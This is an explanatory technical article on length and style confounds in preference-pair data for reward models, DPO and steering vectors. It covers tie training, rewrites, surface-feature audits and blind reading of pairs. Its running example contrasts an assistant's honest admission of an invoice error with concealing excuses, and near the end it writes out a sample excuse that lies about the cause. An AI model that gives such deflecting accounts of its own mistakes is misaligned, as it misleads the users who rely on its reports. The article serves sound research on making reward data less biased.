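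With high-contrast ties, the model did worse when the irrelevant details were unrelated to quality (82.9%) than when they were reversed (86.7%), which doesn't fit the idea that it learned to ignore them. A model that ignored them should do about equally well in both tests, assuming the hotels were equally hard to compare. The difference may arise because all seven details changed together in the ties, so the ties penalised only their combined effect. A model could avoid that penalty by favouring large lobbies and disfavouring new buildings by the same amount. These effects would cancel when the details changed together but add noise when they varied separately.

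The same could happen with length and register. If the longer response in every tie is also the more formal one, a model can learn to reward length and penalize formality and still score the two responses in each tie equally. To prevent this, the ties would also have to include long casual responses and short formal ones.

### Choosing the most useful ties

Training on some ties changes the model more than training on others. If the model already gives both responses the same score, training on the pair changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this difference to select a small number of ties from a larger pool. They train a model on the ordinary pairs alone, use it to measure the lead $m$ in every tie, and keep the ties with the largest leads in either direction. They then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs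 plus the selected ties.

Under simplifying assumptions about how the ties vary, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

$$m \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a lead of 2 scores 1.52 on this measure and one with a lead of 0.2 scores 0.02, so the first should be about 76 times as useful. A more elaborate method also estimates how each tie would move the model's weights. This requires gradients and an estimate of the loss function's curvature, and the method did no better in the language-model tests.

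One of those tests used a new version of the hotel task. To make a tie, the researchers copied the better hotel's profile and replaced only its irrelevant details. In one example, both versions cost $101 a night, have 4.5 stars and are 5.7 miles from the convention centre, but one has 130 employees and the other 46. The other test used pairs of safe and unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety data set. The safe response was always the chosen one, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis into the training pairs so that it nearly always had more of them. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had no diamonds.

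The table shows accuracy with 500 ties after the researchers reversed the link between the irrelevant feature and the better response.

| Choice of ties | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest leads | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage narrows as the selection approaches the whole pool, where both methods use the same ties. Selecting ties therefore mainly saves training effort. The emoji result also shows how much of a confound can remain after adding ties, since the diamonds would not affect a model that relied only on safety.

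High accuracy on reversed data can be misleading, because a model that had learned to penalize diamonds would also do well there. Moya and colleagues therefore include a test in which the irrelevant features carry no information, so a preference for or against them lowers accuracy. In their log-linear simulation, accuracy on this test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 selected ones, so the ties did reduce reliance on the irrelevant features. With the full pool of 500 ties, accuracy on data like the original training set fell slightly, from 86.0% to 84.2%, because the model relied less on a clue that was still valid there.

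### Rewriting responses to change only length or content

Ordinary prose is harder to edit than hotel profiles, whose details are separate, because cutting a response often removes content along with words. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) make two kinds of rewrite for training reward models. One kind changes the length but keeps the content, for example by adding or deleting filler and repeated sentences. The other changes the content but keeps the length about the same, for example by removing details or substituting different information. They sort responses into five length bands, treat those in the same band as equally long, and use a classifier to check whether the meaning is preserved.

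Kim and colleagues first use the rewrites with unchanged content to test pairs for bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. They shorten A to roughly B's length, giving A′, and have the model compare A′ with B. If it now prefers B, length probably decided the original comparison. They repeat this with several rewrites of both responses and treat the pair as biased if more than half of the comparisons reverse the preference.

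For a biased pair, the method adds two pairs to the training data. The first compares A′ with B, and B is the chosen response. The second compares A with a version of A that is equally long but has worse content, and A is chosen. The reward model should then rank B above A, and A above its degraded version. Reward models retrained this way showed less length bias, and the chatbots trained with them gave answers that were more concise and more focused on content.

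The method resembles tie training, but Kim and colleagues exclude ties from training, including the natural tie between A and A′, which have the same content at different lengths. The two responses in each new pair are nearly equal in length, so by the theory above these pairs don't directly counteract a preference for length. They can still help by making content a better predictor of the labels, which leaves less for length to explain.

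The new label for A′ and B also depends on the reward model being repaired. Even when lengths match, that model might prefer B because it is warmer or better formatted, and the new label would then reinforce that preference. This possibility weakens the argument that any preference remaining after lengths are matched must reflect content. Some of the rewrites used to change length also paraphrase the response or change its format, so they could themselves introduce differences in warmth or formatting.

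### Who decides that two responses are equal?

Training on ties requires someone to judge whether two responses are equally good, rather than which is better. People who overrate long answers are likely to misjudge this too. They may call a long response and a short one equal when the short one is better.

Moya and colleagues reply that ties don't have to be exact, as long as the difference in merit is small compared with the difference in the irrelevant feature. In a simulation where the ties also differed slightly in merit, with a variance of 0.1 for each relevant feature and 5 for each irrelevant one, the weights on the irrelevant features still shrank almost as the theory predicts. The ties in their neural-network and hotel experiments were also approximate. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established how much inequality the method can tolerate.

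That answers the objection for random errors, but not for biased ones. In the simulation, the differences in merit were independent of the differences in the irrelevant features, whereas a judge who overrates length makes errors that always favour the longer response. Suppose such a judge treats 100 extra tokens as worth 0.1 points of merit. The judge's ties would then pair a response with one that is 100 tokens longer and 0.1 points worse. Training pushes the model to be indifferent between them, which requires

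$$w_s \times 1 = w_c \times 0.1$$

With a merit weight of 0.6, the ties pull the length weight toward 0.06 instead of zero. This may still be a large improvement on 0.4, but the model ends up weighing length relative to merit as heavily as the judge does, which could be a lot. If the 1-point advantage of longer responses in the MultiPref votes was all bias, the pairs those annotators called equal would be poor training ties whenever the lengths differed much.

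Selecting ties by the model's lead could make this worse. A large lead can mean that the model relies on an irrelevant feature, or that one response is better and the judge missed it, so this rule would tend to select mistaken ties along with useful ones. This couldn't happen in the hotel test, where both versions of a profile had identical quality by construction.

Where possible, constructing the ties is a better answer to the objection. Moya and colleagues suggest editing the irrelevant feature directly when it is known, as with the hotel details. When developers only suspect a feature, such as verbosity or formatting, they can rewrite responses to vary it while preserving the content. For features nobody has thought of, Moya and colleagues suggest forming approximate ties from responses to different prompts, but their experiments don't test this. In the invoice set, varying suspected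 features would mean fixing a list of facts for each admission and writing it up at several lengths and in several registers. A reviewer would then only have to check that every version contains the same facts, which is a much narrower judgement than whether two answers are equally good.

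## Checking a pair set before training

Rewriting responses and adding ties both take effort, so a developer should first check which differences a pair set contains. *AutoLexSteer*, published in September 2026, describes a procedure for this.

### Four filters for lists of clues

The method builds steering vectors that move a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each side of a pair is a list of clues to one of the two words. Both lists might contain "money" and "finance", while "teller" and "account" suggest a bank and "bonds" and "reserve" suggest a treasury. GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduce them to about 130.

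The first filter uses fixed rules to drop a pair if a clue gives the answer away, if a clue is as vague as "thing" or "place", or if the lists differ in length by more than two tokens. A probe could use a larger length difference to tell the lists apart without using their meaning. The rules remove about 18% of the pairs, mostly because a clue gives the answer away or is too vague.

GPT-4o then answers six yes-or-no questions about each remaining pair, including whether the two lists stay in the same subject area and match in style and difficulty. It does this three times, and a pair passes only if every answer is favourable. This check can catch a pair that sets a list of single nouns against a list of prose definitions, which would add a difference in format to the vector.

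The third filter keeps a contrast only if a logistic regression on the model's activations can separate the positive lists from the negative ones with an AUROC of at least 0.70. Contrasts fail if the model hardly represents them, and abstract words such as "ambiguity" and "luck" generally scored lower than concrete ones. The last filter merges near-duplicates so that copies of one idea don't count as separate examples.

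*AutoLexSteer* removed its four filters one at a time to measure what each contributed. An AI judge scored how far steering moved a sentence toward the target word, on a scale from 0 to 2. The score was 1.28 with all four filters, 1.26 without the merging of duplicates, 1.18 without the rules, 1.11 without GPT-4o's check and 0.84 without the separability test. The separability test mattered most for the strength of the vector. *AutoLexSteer* removed the two-token limit together with the other rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate that limit's effect.

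But any consistent difference makes two groups separable. The invoice set would pass on its 60-token gap even if the model had no internal representation of honesty. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, ran into this problem when looking for a direction that separates reasoning from factual recall in a small Qwen3 model. The first version compared mathematics problems with trivia questions, and a classifier given only the number of tokens was right 96.5% of the time. Nabi then matched the lengths more closely. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1, but a classifier given only which words each question contained was also right 96% of the time. The probe may have detected either reasoning or the fact that one group of questions was about mathematics.

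*AutoLexSteer* also tested its filters on behaviours, including honesty as opposed to sycophancy. It had to drop one rule because the rule rejected "truthful" as too close to "honest". Filters written for one kind of pair may need changes before they suit another.

### Measuring the length gap

Full replies can differ in more ways than lists of clues can, so the invoice set needs a longer audit. The table separates the parts of the audit with published support from those that are reasoned advice.

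| Check | Published support | Reasoned advice |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Reporting the average gap and how often one side is longer | Breaking both figures down by topic |
| Surface-only classifier | Using length, punctuation, negation and hedging | Adding formality and sentiment |
| Length vector | Comparing steering vectors by their cosine | Treating a high cosine as a warning |
| Reading | Hiding labels or sources from an AI reviewer | The tally by human readers and the number of pairs |
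| Rewriting | Passing both sides through one model to test a reward model | Doing the same to build training pairs |

For each pair, the developer subtracts the number of tokens in the rejected reply from the number in the chosen one, then calculates the average difference, its standard deviation, and the share of pairs in which the chosen reply is longer. Suppose the honest (chosen) replies in the invoice set are 60 tokens longer on average, with a standard deviation of 25, and are longer in 198 of the 200 pairs. A few very long replies could produce that average, but they couldn't make the honest reply longer in 198 pairs. The standard deviation helps to judge whether a smaller average gap is due to chance. With 200 pairs and a standard deviation of 25 tokens, chance alone would usually produce an average gap of less than 3.5 tokens ($2 \times 25/\sqrt{200}$), and the chosen reply would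 usually be longer in 43% to 57% of pairs.

The token count should come from the tokenizer of the model that will process the pairs, because tokenizers split text differently. An amount such as "£1,480" is one word but may be several tokens, and honest replies about invoices probably contain more amounts than excuses do.

All three figures can look harmless even when the set has a length cue. In this invented version of the set, the 200 pairs cover three topics.

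| Topic | Pairs | Average gap in tokens | Honest reply longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50 | +45 | 48 (96%) |
| Travel | 75 | −15 | 26 (35%) |
| Software | 75 | −15 | 26 (35%) |
| All | 200 | 0 | 100 (50%) |

The average length gap is zero, and the honest reply is longer in exactly half the pairs. Among the billing questions, though, picking the longer reply finds the honest one 96% of the time. A reward model or a model trained with DPO could learn this cue. The length difference would mostly average out in a steering vector built from all 200 pairs, but not in one built from the billing pairs alone.

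### Guessing the chosen side from surface features

Several weak cues can add up to a strong one that a length count won't reveal. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested for this in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. They gave a logistic regression six features of each answer, which measure negation, hedging, length and variety of words. Without the questions as input, it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715.

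Negation contributed most in TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negative words. This is partly natural, since the questions are about popular misconceptions and a true answer often has to deny something. In HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and made-up answers, the cause was length, and the AUROC was 0.973. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. In MedHallu, a medical set, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.710 and all six features gave 0.821, so a developer who measured only length would have underestimated the problem.

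For the invoice set, the features would be length, punctuation, formality and sentiment. If $f_k(A)$ is the value of feature $k$ for reply $A$, the classifier estimates the probability that $A$ is the chosen reply as

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\big(f_k(A) - f_k(B)\big)\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score that depends only on surface features. If it predicts the labels well, a reward model trained on the full text could learn to rely on the same features.

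A developer has to test the classifier on pairs it wasn't trained on. Namjoo and colleagues split the pairs into five groups, keeping the two sides of each pair together, and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four. With 200 pairs, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 54% could easily be chance, but 70% would be a clear warning. For a more exact baseline, a developer can randomly swap the labels within pairs, retrain the classifier, and repeat this many times to see what accuracy chance produces.

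Formality and sentiment scores need more care than length because they come from classifiers, which make mistakes. A sentiment classifier may rate an admission as negative simply because it mentions an error. In that case, the score reflects part of the intended trait, and the pair doesn't need repair.

Length can also distinguish the two sides of a pair when the average difference is small. For *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built a warmth set of 1,000 prompts with five replies each, from very cold to very warm, meant to keep the facts and the degree of agreement with the user fixed. Word count alone sorted single replies into cold, neutral and warm with 48.3% accuracy, not far above the 40% from always guessing one of the larger groups. Using seven surface features, including punctuation and pronouns, raised accuracy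 to 65.6%. For steering, however, they paired the warmest reply with the coldest, and the warmest was longer in 79.5% of pairs, although the average difference was only 7.7 words. They report the problem and recommend such an audit as an "acceptance gate" for steering data.

### Removing the pairs that give most away

When a set fails the test, one option is to delete the worst pairs. Namjoo and colleagues score each pair $i$ by how strongly it supports the shortcut:

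$$b_i = \sum_k |w_k|\,|\Delta_{i,k}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_{i,k}\,\bar\Delta_k > 0\}$$

Here $\Delta_{i,k}$ is the difference in feature $k$ between the two sides of pair $i$, in standard deviations, and $\bar\Delta_k$ is the average difference across the set. The last factor is 1 when the pair's difference has the same sign as the average and 0 otherwise. A pair whose true answer is longer therefore scores high on length only if true answers tend to be longer across the set. The procedure deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC falls to a target. It then restores any deleted pair that doesn't push the AUROC back above the target.

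Deleting pairs and refitting after every deletion left 476 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528. A version that scored all the pairs only once could not get the AUROC below 0.583.

The low AUROC is partly guaranteed, because the procedure chose the pairs to lower it. A separate test is better evidence that the cleaning helped. Namjoo and colleagues trained truth classifiers on the internal representations of nine models and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the surface features typical of true ones. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 26.7% after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 24.2%, so the improvement didn't come from using fewer pairs. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. The Llama classifier still did worse than guessing, which suggests that some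 of the cue survived the cleaning or that the classifier used other cues. Cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine classifiers on 131 naturally written pairs.

Deleting pairs works only if the set contains enough exceptions. In the original invoice set, the honest reply is longer in 198 pairs, so the procedure would have to delete nearly every pair, and the set needs new replies instead.

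### Comparing the vector with a length vector

For steering, a developer can check the finished vector as well as the pairs by comparing it with a second vector, built from the same model and layer using pairs meant to differ only in length. The cosine between the two gives a rough idea of how much the steering vector reflects length, as in the worked example with perpendicular directions.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) made a similar comparison. It built vectors for conciseness, for the language of the answer and for jailbreaking, and the cosines between them stayed close to zero at all depths of the models. So a steering vector doesn't have to overlap with length. But the paper didn't use the cosine to audit pair sets, and there is no fixed cutoff at which a set becomes unusable.

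A cosine also needs a baseline. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) found that two random online comments had an average cosine of 0.924 in one text-embedding model and 0.111 in another. In the first model, 20,000 comments scored 0.904 for similarity to one another when cut to their first 10 words and 0.968 when cut to their first 150, although the authors and topics were the same. These figures come from embeddings of whole texts, and the subtraction in a steering vector should remove much of what all texts share. Even so, the developer should compute the same cosine for a few unrelated traits and worry only if the one for honesty stands out.

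Ready-made pairs exist for such comparisons. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* lists 994 pairs of concise and verbose texts with the same meaning, 1,000 pairs of formal and informal texts, and 1,059 pairs of positive and negative texts, all free to reuse with attribution. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for measuring style, draws on SynthSTEL, a collection of 100 pairs for each of 40 features. It classes eight of these features as registers, such as formal tone and sarcasm.

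Published sets should be checked too. The concise and verbose pairs also vary in style, so a "length" vector from them may include some formality. Even pairs built from a fixed template can differ in length. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* inserts 100 subjects into a fixed sentence for each concept, but its depth pairs contrast "a flower is far away" with "a flower is nearby", so the "far away" side has an extra word in every pair.

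If honesty and length really overlap inside the model, the cosine between their directions will be high even for a clean set, so the developer should also count the tokens in steered answers.

### Reading pairs without the labels

Classifiers and cosines find only the differences that somebody thought to measure. Reading can reveal the others, but a reader who knows which side is supposed to be better will tend to notice the intended trait and overlook the rest. This procedure reduces that risk:

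1. Draw pairs at random, remove the labels, and toss a coin to decide which reply comes first.
2. Give the pairs to someone who doesn't know what trait they are for, and ask for a note of every difference, however trivial.
3. Reveal the labels only when the notes are finished, and count how often each difference favours the chosen side.

Counting the differences a reader notices helps show whether they track the labels. Suppose the reader notes a difference in warmth in 40 pairs. If warmth were unrelated to the labels, the chosen reply would be the warmer one in about 20 of them, give or take 3. If it is the warmer one in 30, warmth is probably a confound.

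A checklist helps people reading the pairs when they run out of differences to look for. *DCRM* (2025), which measures the quality of preference pairs, uses an AI judge to identify the three features in which two responses differ most, without telling it which model wrote which. The paper's list of irrelevant features includes politeness, empathy, certainty, humour, repetitiveness and formality. Verbosity is on its list of relevant features, so a developer who worries about length has to move it to the irrelevant list.

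AI reviewers can also check what should stay the same across replies. Ogasawara and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review all 5,000 warmth replies with the labels hidden. It found every required fact in 94.7% of them. But all five replies met the full specification for only 73.8% of the prompts, so for about a quarter of prompts something besides warmth had changed.

How many pairs are enough depends on how common a flaw the developer is willing to miss. If a flaw affects a share $p$ of the pairs, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ random pairs is

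$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a flaw affects 5% of pairs, a reader who checks 59 random pairs from a large set has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. In a set of only 200 pairs, 51 are enough, because the reader never draws the same pair twice. Both figures assume that the reader recognises the flaw every time it appears. A reader who notices it only half the time needs 119 pairs from a large set. With a set of 200, it would then be simpler to read every pair.

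A 5% flaw may do little harm. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted part of the data for six behaviours, such as power-seeking. Steering mostly held up until 10% to 20% of the pairs were bad, though the kind of flaw made a large difference. Random text hardly changed the vector's direction. Swapped labels mainly made the vector shorter, as expected, since reversing a share $p$ of the pairs shrinks the average difference to $1-2p$ of its former size without changing its direction. Pairs that all demonstrated some other behaviour did the most damage, because they turned the vector toward that behaviour.

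A 5% rate of scattered mistakes is therefore tolerable in a steering set, but a shared flaw deserves attention at a lower rate. Anderson and colleagues also replaced the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to outliers, and this often repaired the damage. It wouldn't help the invoice set, because the long, formal admissions are the typical examples there.

Even careful reading of 59 pairs, or of 200, won't reveal tendencies as faint as the ones that probably made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) also point out in *RATE* that when a language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, a reader can easily confirm that change but is less likely to notice others.

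In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o film reviews full of deliberate typing errors and asked it to change only whether each review began with a vowel. It corrected the spelling as well. A reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, and stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o changed the opening back. The corrected spelling had raised the score, but comparing only the original and the first rewrite would have wrongly suggested that the first letter caused the increase.

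To cancel such side effects, Reber and colleagues compare the first rewrite with the second, since both have been through the same model. This works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. They designed the method to test reward models, but the same idea applies to building pairs. If people wrote the honest invoice replies and a model turned them into excuses, only the excuses would carry the side effects of rewriting. The developer could have the model turn the excuses back into admissions and use those as the honest side, after checking that the facts hadn't changed.

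### What parity costs

Strict matching can discard most of the data. When Nabi paired each reasoning question with a factual one of nearly the same length, only 20 examples were left. Matching the two groups within 10-token length ranges kept 400, but length alone still predicted the group 65% of the time. A steering set can lose some pairs, since Braun found that 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500 for most data sets, with a cosine above 0.95. On that basis, the invoice set could lose about 50 of its 200 pairs. For DPO and reward models, a developer would have to test how many pairs the set can lose.

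Balancing can also remove length preferences that people had good reason to hold. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on WebGPT. They balanced the data for one model so that, within each 10-token range of length differences, the chosen answer was longer about as often as it was shorter.

| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% |
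| Correlation of score with length | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Errors where people chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% |
| Errors where people chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third row length-sensitive and conclude that balancing harms questions that call for detail. That row is weak evidence for this, because they grouped the pairs by whether the longer answer won, not by what the questions needed. Any reward model that stops favouring length will make more mistakes on those pairs. The drop in overall accuracy is stronger evidence, although the votes used to measure it may also be biased towards long answers.

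Their chatbots provide stronger evidence. The one trained with the balanced reward model wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 before this training and 261 with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred its answers 25% of the time and the ordinary version's 45% of the time. Some of that gap may come from GPT-4o's bias towards longer answers, but the chatbot's answers became about a third shorter during training, so it probably learned to prefer short answers. Moya and colleagues' theory predicts the same mistake when developers equalise lengths in data where better answers really are longer.

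Bu and colleagues got better results by letting the reward for length depend on the question. That version was 63.2% accurate, and its chatbot beat the ordinary one 37% to 28%. They also found that the link between length and human ratings varied among forums on cooking, baking, academic life and legal advice. This is a reason to balance length within each kind of question in a pair set, and to keep some questions that need long answers in the test data.

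Padding and trimming avoid discarding pairs but introduce new artifacts. A trimmed reply may lack its last sentence or final full stop, which a classifier could easily detect by counting punctuation. Padding can also distort results, as when Nyoma's repeated notes made a lie detector rank honest answers below lies. *RoutePrism* (2026), a study of how the construction of an AI agent's memory affects its answers, took more precautions. It matched whole prompts to the same token count under a named tokenizer and added neutral text in only one place. It also tested two different neutral texts as padding and measured similar effects with both, at 0.39 and 0.36. A further control kept the question's starting position the same in both prompts, since padding can move it.

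Some traits take more or fewer words to express. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to keep cold replies as long as warm ones and only partly succeeded, because being curt is one way of being cold. Honesty, in contrast, takes more words. A matched version of the invoice pair might have this honest reply: "£1,480 is right. I swapped two digits when I copied the total, and I didn't check it before I sent it to you. The monthly average in my last message is too high for the same reason."

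The concealing reply could then be: "£1,480 is right. Someone must have changed one of the invoices after I added them up, so the total moved. The monthly average in my last message was still correct for the figures that I had then."

The admission and the excuse both have 37 words and the same conversational register. But to reach that length, the excuse now includes a second lie, about the monthly average, so the pair contrasts an admission with a more elaborate deception. A developer who wants to teach a model not to dismiss its mistakes may prefer the short excuse. It would then make sense to accept some difference in length in that pair, include other pairs in which a brief admission is paired with a long excuse, and use ties to reduce any remaining preference for length.
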